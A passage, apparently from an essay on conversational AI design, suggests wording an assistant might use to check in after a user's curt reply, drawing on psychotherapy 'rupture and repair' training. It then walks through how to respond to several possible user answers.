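| Leave room to reject it | "If not, that's fine, and we can carry on with the list." |

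This wording combines several of the manual's strategies. It also resembles the core of repair described in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, which is to invite the client to discuss the problem, explore and validate their experience of it, and take at least partial responsibility. But nobody has tested this wording, and it would sound as scripted as the first reply if the assistant used it after every short answer.

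If the user says they are worried about Sam, the assistant should put the checklist aside and rewrite the message to Sam, which it had written as a routine notice. If the user writes "No, it's that I can't afford the deposit on a new place", the assistant guessed wrong but has still learned the real problem. If the user writes "No, just busy", the assistant should believe them and go back to the move. ALLY's counsellor does much the same when a client says nothing is wrong. But if something else in the conversation suggests the user may be in danger, the assistant should ask about that directly.
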